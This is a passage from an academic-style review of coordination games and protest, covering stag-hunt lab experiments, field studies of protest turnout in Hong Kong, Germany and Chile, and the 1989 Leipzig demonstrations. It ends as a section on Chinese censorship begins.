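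Of the 107 students, 33 chose the highest effort level, 7, in the first round, and only 2 chose the lowest, 1. But by the fourth round the lowest choice in every group was 1, and in the tenth round 77 students chose 1. Van Huyck and colleagues then made effort free for a few rounds, and most students moved up to 7. When effort became costly again, the groups fell back to the lowest level.

Fixed pairs mostly reached 7. Group size explains part of the difference. A student choosing only between 7 and 1 should choose 7 if he thinks there is at least an even chance that everyone else will too. In a pair, his partner needs to be only 50 percent likely to choose 7, but in a group of fifteen, each of the other fourteen needs to be about 95 percent likely to do so. Fixed partners also have time to learn, since one can choose 7 for a round or two at his own expense to show the other that it is safe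 to follow. Pairs that changed every round did not settle on 7 in the same way, so continuing contact explains part of the fixed pairs' success.

Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to players' uncertainty about each other and to the way they adapt over time. He compares it with the predictions of evolutionary stability, an idea from the biologist John Maynard Smith. High effort is fragile by that standard. If everyone is choosing 7 and one student slips to 6, that student earns $1.20, which is less than before but more than the $1.10 everyone else earns. Players who copy the most successful member of the group will then choose 6 too.

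Later experimenters found ways to move groups out of bad equilibria. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reviews two of them, both using a game in which coordination is easier because payoffs depend on the group's median choice instead of its lowest. In one, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil auctioned the right to play. Groups that had paid to enter came close to the best equilibrium, which groups without an auction never did. Players may have inferred from the price that everyone else expected to do well, though the auction may also have selected optimists. In the other, Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer changed the payoffs midway so that a group could make money only at a high median. The median rose when everybody knew about the change, but stayed the same when each player knew only that his own payoffs had changed.

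### What best predicts cooperation

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck tested whether the critical belief p* is enough to predict what players do. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games* (2001), they compared three games that all have a p* of 0.8 but differ in how much a player loses by choosing the wrong action.

| Incentive to reply correctly | Both cooperate (R) | Defect on a cooperator (T) | Both defect (P) | Cooperate alone (S) | Loss from wrongly defecting | Loss from wrongly cooperating |
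|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 45 | 35 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Medium | 45 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Weak | 45 | 42 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 12 |

The players belonged to groups of eight and met random opponents from their group for 75 rounds. If p* were all that mattered, the three games should have gone the same way. Instead, the stronger the incentive, the more reliably the players moved to joint defection. (In the game with the strong incentive T is less than P, so it is not quite a stag hunt, although the best replies are the same.)

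The three games also differ in how safe defecting is. Cooperating pays either 45 or 0 in all of them, while the two payoffs from defecting are 5 apart in the first game, 20 apart in the second and 30 apart in the third. Defecting is therefore safest in the game with the strongest incentive to avoid a wrong reply. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* varied the incentive and the riskiness separately in three new games. Raising the loss from a wrong reply had no effect on how often players made each choice as long as the relative riskiness of the two choices stayed the same. When only the relative riskiness changed, the safe choice became much more common. The players in the earlier experiment may therefore have been responding to how little they could lose by defecting.

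Pedro Dal Bó, Guillaume Fréchette and Jeongbin Kim (2021) studied p* across a much larger set of games, pooling data from eight earlier experiments and running a new one that varied the payoffs more systematically. More people hunted stag in games where stag was the better choice for a wider range of beliefs (the range equals 1 − p*). Differences in people's attitudes to risk did not account for this result. But in some games most players chose hare even though stag was risk-dominant, and in others the reverse happened.

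The theories of global games and of rare mistakes both predict that players switch from cooperating to not cooperating when p* rises past one half. The experiments suggest that cooperation instead falls gradually as p* rises. If so, a ruler who makes punishment slightly harsher should expect slightly fewer rebels, however harsh the punishment already is.

### Promises before play

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), two players each earned 1,000 points if both cooperated. A defector earned 800 whatever the other did, and a lone cooperator earned nothing, so cooperating had the higher expected payoff only if the other player was more than 80 percent likely to cooperate (p* = 0.8). In some sessions one player could first send a non-binding message saying what he intended to do, and in others both could do so simultaneously. Over the last 11 of 22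 rounds, both players cooperated in none of the pairs without messages, 53 percent of those with one-way messages and 90 percent of those with two-way messages. The figure for one-way messages had been higher in the first 11 rounds, at 65 percent.

Crawford takes this as evidence that talk works by reassuring the players. Each already knows which outcome is best but wants to hear that the other will risk it, so it helps if both speak. When people want to act together but disagree about the plan, it works better if only one speaks. In the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to meet but prefer different places, they met 95 percent of the time when only one could speak, 55 percent when both spoke at once and 41 percent when neither spoke. These results suggest that conspirators who doubt each other's courage would benefit from exchanging promises, while those who cannot agree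 on a date would do better to let one person choose it.

Aumann objected that a player who intends to defect will also promise to cooperate. This matters little in Cooper's game, where a defector gets 800 whatever the other player does and so gains nothing by lying. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton gave defectors a reason to lie by changing the payoffs, so that a defector earned 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 if he did not. Players announced cooperation 81 percent of the time but cooperated only 42 percent of the time. When they could not talk, they cooperated 19 percent of the time. After both players had announced cooperation, they kept their word only half the time, compared with 96 percent in a repetition of Cooper's game.

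A third game in the same study gave players a clear reason to tell the truth. They announced cooperation only about half the time and cooperated about 30 percent of the time. Honest communication can therefore leave a group in the safe equilibrium, because some players truthfully say they will play safe.

Charness got much better results from promises in games of the kind Aumann described. The 252 participants, mostly undergraduates in Barcelona, played for ten rounds and changed partners within groups of six. In each pair, one player, chosen at random, marked his intended action on a slip of paper, which the experimenter passed to his partner. Joint cooperation paid 90 pesetas, joint defection 70 and defecting on a cooperator 80. Cooperating alone paid 50, 10 or 0, which put p* at 67, 86 or 88 percent.

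When senders wrote their messages before choosing an action, 95 percent of the messages were promises to cooperate, and senders kept 94 percent of those promises. Listeners believed them almost as consistently, and the three values of p* made no noticeable difference. Without messages, the share of players who cooperated fell from 55–60 percent in the first two rounds to 35–40 percent in the last two.

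Charness then had senders commit to an action before they wrote the message, and the listeners knew this. Joseph Farrell had suggested in 1988 that Aumann's argument is strongest in that case. Senders still promised cooperation 82 percent of the time, but now only 57 percent of those promises were true. Of the six groups in this treatment, two cooperated almost throughout and two soon stopped cooperating. The results were not significantly different from those without messages on the strictest statistical test.

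| Experiment | Who sent messages | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Nobody | 0% |
| | One player | 53% |
| | Both players | 90% |
| Charness, stag hunts | Nobody | 16% |
| | One player, before acting | 86% |
| | One player, after acting | 38% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | One player, before acting | 2% |

The prisoner's dilemma in the last row tested whether players kept promises simply because they had put them in writing. Senders promised to cooperate in 71 of 90 pairs but cooperated in only 7 of those 71. The promises in the stag hunts worked, as Farrell and Rabin had expected, because a player whose partner believed him earned more by keeping his promise.

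Aumann was therefore wrong to conclude that such promises convey no information, but their value depends on details that his theory leaves out. When Charness used Clark's payoffs with his own procedure, 90 percent of choices were cooperative, compared with 42 percent in Clark's experiment. Clark had different participants and had both players send messages at the same time. Charness did not determine which difference mattered.

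A message from outside the group can also help people coordinate. Crawford describes an experiment in which players had several equally good equilibria to choose from, and the experimenter publicly suggested one but could not enforce it. Pairs coordinated 98 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent without a suggestion. They seldom followed suggestions of a wasteful equilibrium (17 to 25 percent) or an unfair one (16 percent). This supports Weingast's claim that a constitution can act as a focal point, but it also suggests that citizens will ignore a constitution most of them think is bad for them.

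### How people decide whether to attack

Economists developed much of the theory of regime change to explain attacks on currencies. Heinemann's *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games* describes how traders who expect a devaluation sell the currency and, if enough of them sell, force the central bank to devalue when it would otherwise have held the exchange rate. Like rebels, sellers do well only if enough others join in.

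*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports an experiment in which groups of fifteen played this game. In one version, each player chose between a safe 20 points and attacking. Attackers earned Y points each if the attack succeeded and nothing if it failed, and Y varied between decisions. An attack succeeded if at least (80 − Y)/4 players joined, so it needed ten attackers when Y was 40 but only five when Y was 60. In some sessions everyone saw the exact value of Y, while in others each player received a private estimate that could be up to 10 points off.

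If all fifteen players could have trusted each other, they should have attacked whenever Y was above 20. Under the theory of global games, a player who thinks every possible number of other attackers is equally likely should attack only if Y is at least 44. At that value an attack needs nine players, and he sees a 7 in 15 chance that at least eight others will join him, so attacking is worth slightly more on average than the safe 20 points.

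The players used thresholds, as the theory predicts, attacking when Y was high enough and otherwise taking the safe payoff. When the payoffs changed, the thresholds moved in the predicted direction. But players who saw the exact value of Y attacked at lower values than the global-game solution predicts, which brought them closer to the best outcome for the group. Players with private estimates of Y behaved more as the theory predicts.

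But the difference between exact and private information was small, and the outcome was about as easy to predict in both cases. This counts against the theory's prediction that exact public information restores two equilibria, since groups with that information could have ended up almost anywhere between attacking at 20 and attacking only when one person could succeed alone. Applied to rebellion, the results suggest that the formula θ\* = 1 − c somewhat overstates how safe a regime is. They also suggest that a censor gains less from making public facts private than the theory predicts.

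### A ruler who divides his subjects

In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*, Cason and Mui (2007) had one person play Weingast's ruler and one person play each of the two groups of citizens. The ruler can take 6 points from either citizen or from both. Half of what he takes is lost, so he gains 3 points per victim. If he robs only one citizen, he gives 1 of his 3 points to the other. The citizens then decide separately whether to pay 1 point to challenge him, and the theft fails only if both do.

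When the leader robs both players, they are in a stag hunt that strongly favours resistance. Each risks 1 point to gain 5, so resisting is worthwhile if the probability that the other resists is above p* = 1/6. When the leader robs only one player, the bystander gains 1 point by acquiescing and loses 1 point by joining a successful challenge, both compared with no theft.

When groups changed every round and the players could not send messages, leaders left both players alone only 7 percent of the time. When the two players could send each other non-binding messages about whether they would resist, this rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether the messages came before or after the leader's decision. If the leader could read the messages, the players changed what they wrote, and the leader used the messages to choose a victim.

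If bystanders were purely selfish, they would never resist, and talk would make no difference. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, explain the effect by supposing that some people dislike seeing the leader profit. Suppose the bystander has 9 points after accepting the bribe and values seeing the theft fail at 3 points. A joint challenge is then worth 10 to him (7 points plus the 3), while challenging alone leaves him with 8. This makes the game a stag hunt with a p* of 1/2. The victim doesn't know whether the bystander is such a person, but a message can help him find out.

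Weingast had argued that repetition would protect the victim, because the bystander may need help later. Cason and Mui tested this with 378 people in sessions of nine. Some trios stayed together for 50 rounds, some for 8, and some until an eight-sided die came up 8, so that they could not know which round would be the last. Repetition reduced divide-and-rule, but leaders still used it at least half the time. Whether players knew when the game would end made little difference.

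One reason is that the leader can also remember what happened, and can punish a bystander who resists by making that person the next victim. In 9 of the eight-round games in which the leader went on to transgress most of the time, the bystander alone resisted a divide-and-rule theft in the first round. The leader turned on that bystander in 8 of them. In another 13, the victim and the bystander both resisted in the first round, and the leader still switched to the former bystander in 10. A bystander who helps therefore risks losing 6 points in the next round, with no assurance that the person he helped will return the favour.

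Cason and Mui confirmed this explanation by shuffling the other two players' labels each round, so that the leader could not tell who had resisted before. Bystanders then resisted significantly more often, and joint resistance became more common. Early resistance could also help stop the stealing. In 30 of the eight-round games, the leader tried divide-and-rule but later gave up stealing, and in 26 of these a bystander had resisted.

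Most leaders soon stopped trying to rob both players at once. Almost half of these attempts came in the first ten rounds, when the players defeated 69 percent of them by resisting together. After that, more than 95 percent of thefts had a single victim.

Private messages substantially reduced divide-and-rule even in groups that played repeatedly, and repetition without messages was no more effective than messages between people who met only once. The bystander's message mattered most, because it gave the victim a reason to resist if the bystander said he would, and a chance to avoid a hopeless challenge if he said he would acquiesce. Players' stated intentions also helped them coordinate more than the record of their past choices did.

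### Small stakes and no police

In Charness's experiment, a cooperator could miss out on at most 70 pesetas, about 47 cents, in a session that paid about $10 on average. In Cason and Mui's game, a player whose challenge failed lost 1 point and could challenge again in the next round. The leader could target a player but could not lock him up, increase the penalty for resisting, or block or forge the players' messages.

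The experimenters also removed most of what makes people angry or loyal. Cason and Mui's instructions called the leader "Person 1" and his choice of whom to rob an "earnings square", and the other players chose X or Y instead of resisting or acquiescing. This neutral wording keeps players' attention on the payoffs, but citizens who have watched the police beat a neighbour may resist when these players would not, or may be too frightened to try.

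In most of the experiments named here where p* can be measured, it is below 90 percent. In the hunters' game, lowering the payoff for acting alone from 0 to −100, a crude stand-in for torture or death, raises p* from 75 to 99 percent. Charness's senders kept 94 percent of their promises, which was reliable enough for every stag hunt he tested but would not be for this modified game. People might promise more carefully if a broken promise could kill someone, but anyone relying on a promise would also have to consider that the person making it could be an informer.

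## Field experiments and surveys among protesters

Researchers cannot set the payoffs of a street protest as they can in a laboratory game. The stag hunt describes a protest only if taking part is a strategic complement, meaning that people are more willing to join when they expect more others to join. If people are more likely to stay home when they expect a bigger crowd, taking part is a strategic substitute, and free-riding describes their behavior better.

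A survey alone can't show whether expecting a large crowd affects people's decision to join a protest. Keen protesters often have keen friends, which may lead them to expect large crowds, so expectations and attendance can rise together even if neither affects the other. Researchers therefore have to change what people expect and then see who goes.

### Students before a march in Hong Kong

Hong Kong's democrats used to march every 1 July, the anniversary of the city's return from Britain to China in 1997. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a national security bill, and the government withdrew it. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied the 2016 march through an experiment with students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

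A week before the march, the students said online whether they planned to go. They then guessed what percentage of the students in the study planned to go, and what percentage would actually go. Each guess within two percentage points of the truth earned a bonus of HK$10, a little over one US dollar. Seventeen percent were planning to march or leaning towards it. The average guess was close to this, but individual guesses varied widely.

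The day before the march, the researchers reminded a random two thirds of the students what they had guessed about others' plans and told them the true figure. All the students then guessed again how many would actually march, and two weeks after the march they reported whether they had gone. The results cover the 1,234 students who had lived in Hong Kong since before high school and completed all three surveys.

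A student who guessed 5 percent learned that more people planned to march than he had thought, while one who guessed 40 percent learned that fewer did. Cantoni and colleagues analysed the two groups separately because opposite reactions could have cancelled out in an overall average.

| First guess about others' plans | Students | Effect of the true figure on expected turnout | Marched, not told the figure | Marched, told the figure |
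|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 873 | +4.5 points | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Too high | 361 | −9.5 points | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students who came to expect more marchers were less likely to march, and those who came to expect fewer were more likely to. Over the whole sample, each extra percentage point of turnout that a student expected among the other students lowered that student's chance of marching by about 0.55 percentage points. Cantoni and colleagues warn against taking this estimate too literally, because learning the true figure also changed some students' expectations about the crowd as a whole.

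The result is based on only 37 marchers (calculated from the percentages in the table), or 3 percent of the students. Among students whose guesses had been too high, 18 of the 248 who were told the figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who weren't. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. The evidence from students whose guesses had been too low is weaker and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

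The students might also have lied about marching. To check their candor, the researchers asked some of them sensitive political questions directly and let others answer without revealing which statements they agreed with. Support for Hong Kong's independence was about the same either way, although students admitted more support for violence when their answers were hidden. They were therefore probably willing to report attending a peaceful march. Some students might have wanted to please the researchers, or taken others' plans as a sign that the cause was good, but either motive would have made them keener to march on learning that more people were going, which is the opposite of what the study found.

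### A climate strike and two far-right rallies

Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, repeated the design in Germany's four largest cities. They surveyed 1,510 adults before the Global Climate Strike of 20 September 2019, the first to which the organizers had explicitly invited adults. About 11 percent of the respondents took part in their local rally. When a person expected turnout among the other respondents to be one percentage point higher, their own chance of going fell by about two thirds of a point.

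In the raw data, people who expected higher turnout were slightly more likely to go, so a survey alone would have suggested that people's decisions to attend were complements. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The information moved expectations by only about five points on average, but the fitted model predicts an implausible 59 percent attendance if everyone's expectation fell by 40 points. Participants also reported their attendance in December, more than two months after the strike.

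*Political Activists as Free-Riders* (2019) found that activists treated their peers' effort as a substitute for their own outside protest as well. In the experiment, canvassers for a major European party received true information about how much canvassing their peers intended to do. Those who learned that their peers intended to do more than they had believed did less themselves. The party's smartphone app recorded the canvassing, so the result doesn't depend on the canvassers' memory or honesty.

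*Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, a study of rival demonstrations by Hager, Hensel and colleagues, found both complements and substitutes. The researchers used Facebook to recruit 1,464 people before two rallies by the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, in Berlin in May 2018 and Erfurt in May 2019. Some participants supported the AfD and others the counter-demonstrations. Each participant saw an expert forecast of turnout for each side, chosen at random from a low and a high forecast. In Berlin, for example, the low forecast was 5,000 and the high forecast was 10,000.

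AfD supporters who saw a high turnout forecast for their own rally were about 6 percentage points less likely to say they would go than those who saw a low one. Among supporters of the counter-demonstrations, a high forecast for their own side made people about 6 points more likely to say they would go. The forecast for the opposing side had no detectable effect on either group.

These figures measure intentions. The researchers also asked participants to send a photograph of themselves at the demonstration, but few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. The Berlin photographs fit the same pattern, but the effect was statistically significant only for the counter-demonstrators.

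Hager and colleagues attribute the difference to social rewards. The counter-demonstrations offered club music in Berlin and a free pop concert in Erfurt, while the AfD's rallies offered speeches. Counter-demonstrators also knew more people who had protested before and could expect more approval. In a survey of the general population, 43 percent said they would praise the Berlin counter-demonstrators and 24 percent said they would scorn them. For the AfD's demonstrators, the figures were 20 and 54 percent. A large crowd makes a street party better but does little for someone who came only to add to the numbers. The explanation is plausible but tentative, because the researchers had not registered it in advance and the two camps differ in other ways, including age.

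### Absent classmates in Chile

In 2011 Chilean students held national protest days to demand cheaper and less segregated education, and hundreds of thousands of high-school pupils skipped school. In *Collective action in networks*, González (2020) used attendance records for about 500,000 pupils on 16 June, the first massive protest day, when 21 percent were absent, compared with an average of 7 percent the year before.

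González defined a pupil's network as everyone who had shared a class with the pupil since 2007, about 80 people on average. Pupils and their classmates may skip school for the same reasons, so González looked for differences in classmates' behavior that came from outside the pupil's own school. Some classmates had previously shared classes with pupils who now attended other schools. If many of those pupils at other schools had been absent during an earlier protest in May, the classmates were more likely to be absent in June. González assumed that the May absences could affect the pupil only through these classmates.

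On average, a ten-percentage-point rise in absence within a pupil's network made the pupil about one point more likely to be absent. Absences had little effect until about half the network was missing, and a much larger effect after that. Pupils were about 20 points more likely to stay away when nearly everyone in their network was absent than when almost everyone attended. This pattern fits Granovetter's account of thresholds.

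Skipping school is only a rough measure of protest. González used crowd estimates and a count of school uniforms in a video to calculate that only about 22 percent of the additional absentees in Santiago attended the main rally. Others protested around their schools or stayed at home. Pupils might also stay away because teachers are unlikely to cover new material in a half-empty classroom. Even pupils with no interest in education policy would then have more reason to skip school when others did.

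Cantoni and colleagues criticize studies like this one because they can't separate the different ways peers influence protest. A Chilean pupil whose classmates joined a protest may have learned from them when and where it was, or how strong the movement had become, as well as how many people were going. However, González found that the effect was stronger in small networks and no stronger in places with mobile internet coverage, which suggests that conformity mattered more than information.

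Even if the pupils were responding only to one another's absence, their influence on one another might be too weak to produce a stag hunt. A full classroom and an empty one can both be stable only if, at some point, ten more absences lead to more than ten others. González's model has only one equilibrium if a one-point rise in a network's absence raises a pupil's own chance of absence by less than one point. His estimates are below that limit, so by this measure the pupils influenced one another, but not strongly enough to create two self-fulfilling outcomes.

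### Strangers, friends and police

The Hong Kong and climate-strike experiments changed what people believed about a large group of mostly strangers. Cantoni and colleagues think their students already knew whether their close friends would march, so the information probably didn't change those expectations. The Chilean result concerns current and former classmates. The two results are compatible because someone can rely on strangers to protest without him and still go because his friends are going.

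A second experiment in Hong Kong, reported in *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019), looked directly at social ties. The researchers gave randomly chosen students an indirect incentive to attend one protest, and varied how many students in the same subject and year received it. Students who attended the first protest because of the incentive were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. Hager and colleagues count this study and González's as evidence of complements. *Protest without Romance*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bayreuth, also reports that participation spreads through social networks in the United States, but it relies on a statistical model instead of an experiment.

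The threat of repression can make a larger expected turnout either discourage or encourage a person from protesting. The Hong Kong students thought a larger march was more likely to succeed and also more likely to provoke a crackdown. Suppose police have a 5 percent chance of breaking up a march of 10,000 and a 50 percent chance of breaking up a march of 100,000. When they break up a march, they arrest one marcher in five from the small crowd and one in 25 from the large one. The larger crowd then raises each marcher's risk of arrest from 1 percent to 2 percent. Under a dictatorship that breaks up every protest, it would cut that risk from 20 percent to 4 percent. Cantoni and colleagues therefore expect protest decisions to be substitutes mainly where the government tolerates small protests, and complements where any protest is illegal.

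Cantoni and colleagues also suggest that some people march to show their friends how committed they are, and that joining a small march shows this better than joining a large one. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought had more strongly antiauthoritarian friends than other marchers did. Cantoni and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and there were too few marchers to support a stronger conclusion.

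### Whether an annual march is a stag hunt

If people were always less likely to protest when they expected others to, they would not be waiting for assurance that others will act, and a convincing announcement of a large turnout would keep some of them at home. Suppose a recruitment drive would raise turnout by ten points if expectations stayed the same. If each additional point of expected turnout reduces actual turnout by 0.55 points, the increase shrinks to about 6.5 points once people foresee it. A government would then have reason to publicize its opponents' plans, and organizers would have reason to understate them.

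Organizers of the July marches in Hong Kong consistently reported higher attendance than independent estimates, while police reported lower attendance. This doesn't prove that people were more likely to march when they expected a larger crowd, because a high count can impress the government after a march even if the prospect of a large crowd keeps some people at home.

*Protest Puzzles* (Shadmehr 2021) defends the coordination view by arguing that the direction of the effect depends on the protest's goal. In its model, everyone benefits from a successful protest whether or not they took part, so a citizen has reason to go only if his participation might decide the outcome. Suppose he is one of eleven people. A modest demand succeeds if three of them protest, while toppling the ruler takes nine. The table shows the probability that his participation is decisive if the other ten choose independently.

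| Chance that each of the others protests | Modest demand (3 of 11 needed) | Toppling the ruler (9 of 11 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 4% | 4% |
| 70% | 0.1% | 23% |

As a potential protester becomes more confident that others will turn out, his own participation matters less to a modest protest, where it is a substitute for theirs, and more to an attempt to topple the ruler, where it is a complement. The 2016 march in Hong Kong was a modest protest, since it aimed to denounce the city's chief executive for alleged corruption and rally support for democratic parties before an election. Cantoni and colleagues agree that complements are more likely in an uprising that will either remove a dictator or be crushed.

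Tullock argued that one person hardly ever decides the outcome in a country of millions. Shadmehr answers that a larger country also has more people who would benefit, and that citizens care about them a little. Suppose Tullock's labourer lives in a country of a million people where freedom is worth 1,000 days' wages to each. If he values a stranger's gain at a thousandth of his own, a successful revolt is worth about a million days' wages to him. In Shadmehr's equilibrium, a citizen who is just willing to join has about a one in a million chance of being decisive, so the labourer would give up about one day's wages to take part. This sacrifice is modest, but it is a thousand times what he would give up if he cared only about himself.

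The model also implies that a weak regime can be safer than a slightly stronger one, because the weak regime's opponents are more tempted to leave the rebelling to others.

The size of the goal can't explain all the field results. AfD supporters and counter-demonstrators were both deciding whether to attend a legal rally, not trying to bring down the state, but they reacted in opposite ways to a high turnout forecast. The Chilean pupils wanted to change education policy and still followed their classmates. Social rewards and ties between friends seem to matter at least as much as how many people a protest needs.

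The field experiments also differ from an uprising in how they inform people. The Hong Kong students received the true figure privately, so they couldn't tell who else had seen it. Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, designed an experiment with 5,200 women in Kyrgyzstan to address this problem. They argue that privately telling a woman that most people support women's political activism may not change her behavior if she thinks others still believe that most people don't.

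Researchers can prepare such experiments only for protests whose dates they know in advance, and a government that lets organizers advertise a date usually intends to tolerate the event. The available experiments therefore come mostly from protests where Shadmehr, as well as Cantoni and colleagues, would expect decisions to protest to be strategic substitutes. Attempts to overthrow a ruler, which matter most for the stag hunt, are the hardest to test this way because researchers seldom know about them two weeks ahead.

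## Historical cases: Leipzig, military coups and the end of the Cold War

In the autumn of 1989, the people of Leipzig had to decide on thirteen Mondays in a row whether to join an uprising. The East German government had looked secure for a generation. Half a million people rose against it in June 1953, according to *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997). The authorities crushed that revolt, and no mass demonstration followed for 36 years.

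### Leipzig, Monday by Monday

If the Leipzig protests were a stag hunt, turnout should have jumped once people had reason to expect others to join them, even if their grievances had hardly changed. People also needed a time and place that everyone already knew, because nobody could safely announce one. St Nicholas's Church held prayers for peace every Monday from five to six, and anyone could be near the church at six without openly joining a protest. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues, stresses that no group organized the gathering of 9 October.

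The Monday protests began on 4 September with about 1,200 people at the church, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*, and agents of the Stasi, the secret police, tore down their banners. A week later police arrested 120 people. On 25 September police lines blocked the way to the market, so the crowd walked along the ring road around the city centre. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* puts the marchers at about 5,000 and says the police did not act against them because they were surprised. On 2 October up to 20,000 people broke through one police cordon and then met officers with helmets, shields, batons and dogs.

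The usual estimate of the Leipzig crowd on 9 October is 70,000, which is almost certainly too low. *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹* (Opp, 2012) reports that 26 percent of the Leipzigers who answered a survey in 1990 said they had marched that night, whereas 70,000 people would have been about 13 percent of the city. Opp and a colleague also measured the area the crowd had filled, 41,500 square metres. Photographs suggested three or four people per square metre, which gives a crowd of between 124,500 and 166,000. The lower figure came from four opposition members in the parish office who needed a number to give journalists. One said 50,000, another said 90,000, and they settled on 70,000.

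| Monday in 1989 | Reported turnout |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 25 September | 5,000 |
| 2 October | up to 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 (Opp: 124,500–166,000) |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 250,000–300,000 |
| 30 October | 300,000 |
| 6 November | 300,000–500,000 |

The later figures come from EGO's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989*, German History in Documents and Images and Leipzig Travel. For 6 November, Lohmann gives more than 300,000 demonstrators and the Museum in der Runden Ecke up to 500,000. Opposition members kept guessing crowd sizes after 9 October, and one recalled that their contact in Berlin always told them there had to be more people than the Monday before. Part of the steady rise may therefore be due to how they made their estimates.

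In a coordination model, what people believed about turnout matters more than the true number. East Germans could learn about the marches from friends or West German television, but hardly from their own newspapers. The party press did not print even a short notice of a demonstration until 17 October (Berliner Zeitung, 2025).

### The night of 9 October

Two days before the march, police had violently broken up protests on East Germany's fortieth anniversary. In Leipzig the authorities mobilized 8,000 police, soldiers and Stasi men. They also told hospitals to prepare beds, according to a discussion of Mary Elise Sarotte's history of 1989 in The New York Review of Books. Word got out, and Chronik der Wende's *Monday, 9. October 1989* reports that people feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier.

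At least three times as many people came as the week before, although in a stag hunt such threats should keep people at home. The turnout figures fit two explanations. The 20,000 marchers on 2 October may have raised people's confidence in one another by more than the threats raised the risk, or the beatings may have made people angry enough to march despite worse odds.

Both sides also had to show restraint that evening. Neither the marchers nor most of the police wanted a battle, but a thrown stone or a nervous officer could have started one, as in Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar. That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur summoned three party officials to his home. Together with a church representative and a writer, they prepared an appeal for calm. Leipzig radio broadcast the appeal and churches announced it (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Civil rights activists handed out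 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to refrain from violence. Both sides heard much the same message and had reason to think the other had heard it too.

The order to act was still in force when the crowd reached the central station. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* recounts that the police chief suggested a retreat after seeing the size of the crowd. Nobody could reach Erich Honecker, the head of the party, by telephone, so the acting party secretary in Leipzig revoked the order himself, though a more obedient official might have waited for Berlin. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m.

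The government had also become weaker. The National Security Archive (2009) emphasizes that Hungary opened its border with Austria on 11 September 1989, which let East Germans leave for the West, and that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, advised against force. Soviet troops had helped put down the 1953 rising, when half a million people attacked a regime that, in terms of the regime-change game, was too strong for them. The crowd in 1989 was smaller, but the regime had lost its outside protection. Coordination helps explain how that crowd formed, and the loss of Soviet backing may explain why it succeeded.

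### What a crowd tells the people who stay at home

In *Now out of Never*, Kuran applied his theory of hidden preferences to the revolutions of 1989. In his account, each march showed East Germans how many others had been hiding their dislike of the government.

Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) instead treats turnout as a source of information about the regime. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. In her account, people have scattered private knowledge of how bad the regime is, and a march makes some of it public. *Rationality, Revolution, Revolt*, her working paper on the same theory, holds that a march's effect depends on the difference between actual and expected turnout. The effect also depends on who marches, because onlookers discount extremists, who would protest against almost any government, but learn something when moderates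 join them.

Suppose 20,000 people march in a city where people expected 10,000, and 20,000 march in another city where people expected 40,000. If people look only for safety in numbers, the two crowds should encourage them equally. On Lohmann's account, people infer from the first crowd that the regime is worse than they thought, and from the second that it is not so bad, so the movement in the second city may fade despite its size.

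The two theories are hard to separate in the weeks before 9 October, because each march both made the next one safer and revealed discontent. Lohmann's theory better explains the later cycles, when protesters no longer feared the police but turnout still rose and fell. Its weakness is that nobody surveyed Leipzigers before each march about how many people they expected to march, and the published turnout figures were guesses.

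Lohmann and Opp also disagreed about why people marched when one more marcher could hardly matter. Opp's survey work, including *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, emphasized discontent combined with people's sense of their own influence. He and his colleagues concluded that people overrated that influence.

Lohmann answered with a game in which nobody makes this mistake. Ten people would each gain 1 from a change of regime, and three must protest to bring it about. Each has a private cost of protesting, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and protests if that cost is below the chance that their own participation will decide the outcome. The game has three equilibria. Nobody protests in the first, each person protests with probability 3.6 percent in the second, and each protests with probability 28 percent in the third. These probabilities imply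 that the revolt succeeds about once in 200 attempts in the second equilibrium and about 57 percent of the time in the third, even though the people have the same grievances and costs in both.

In Lohmann's example, if everyone overrates their influence by a tenth, the highest probability of protesting rises only from 28 to 30 percent. Lohmann also pointed out that Opp's respondents already knew, in late 1990, that they had won, which could have changed how influential they remembered feeling. Opp replied that surveys reveal more about protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions does. Lohmann's example shows that people can protest without overrating their influence, but it can't show whether Leipzigers overrated theirs.

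### What Chinese censors remove

If governments survive because their subjects fail to coordinate, a ruler should worry less about complaints than about news of people gathering. King, Pan and Roberts tested this in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). In the first half of 2011, they downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could read them, then checked later whether each post was still there.

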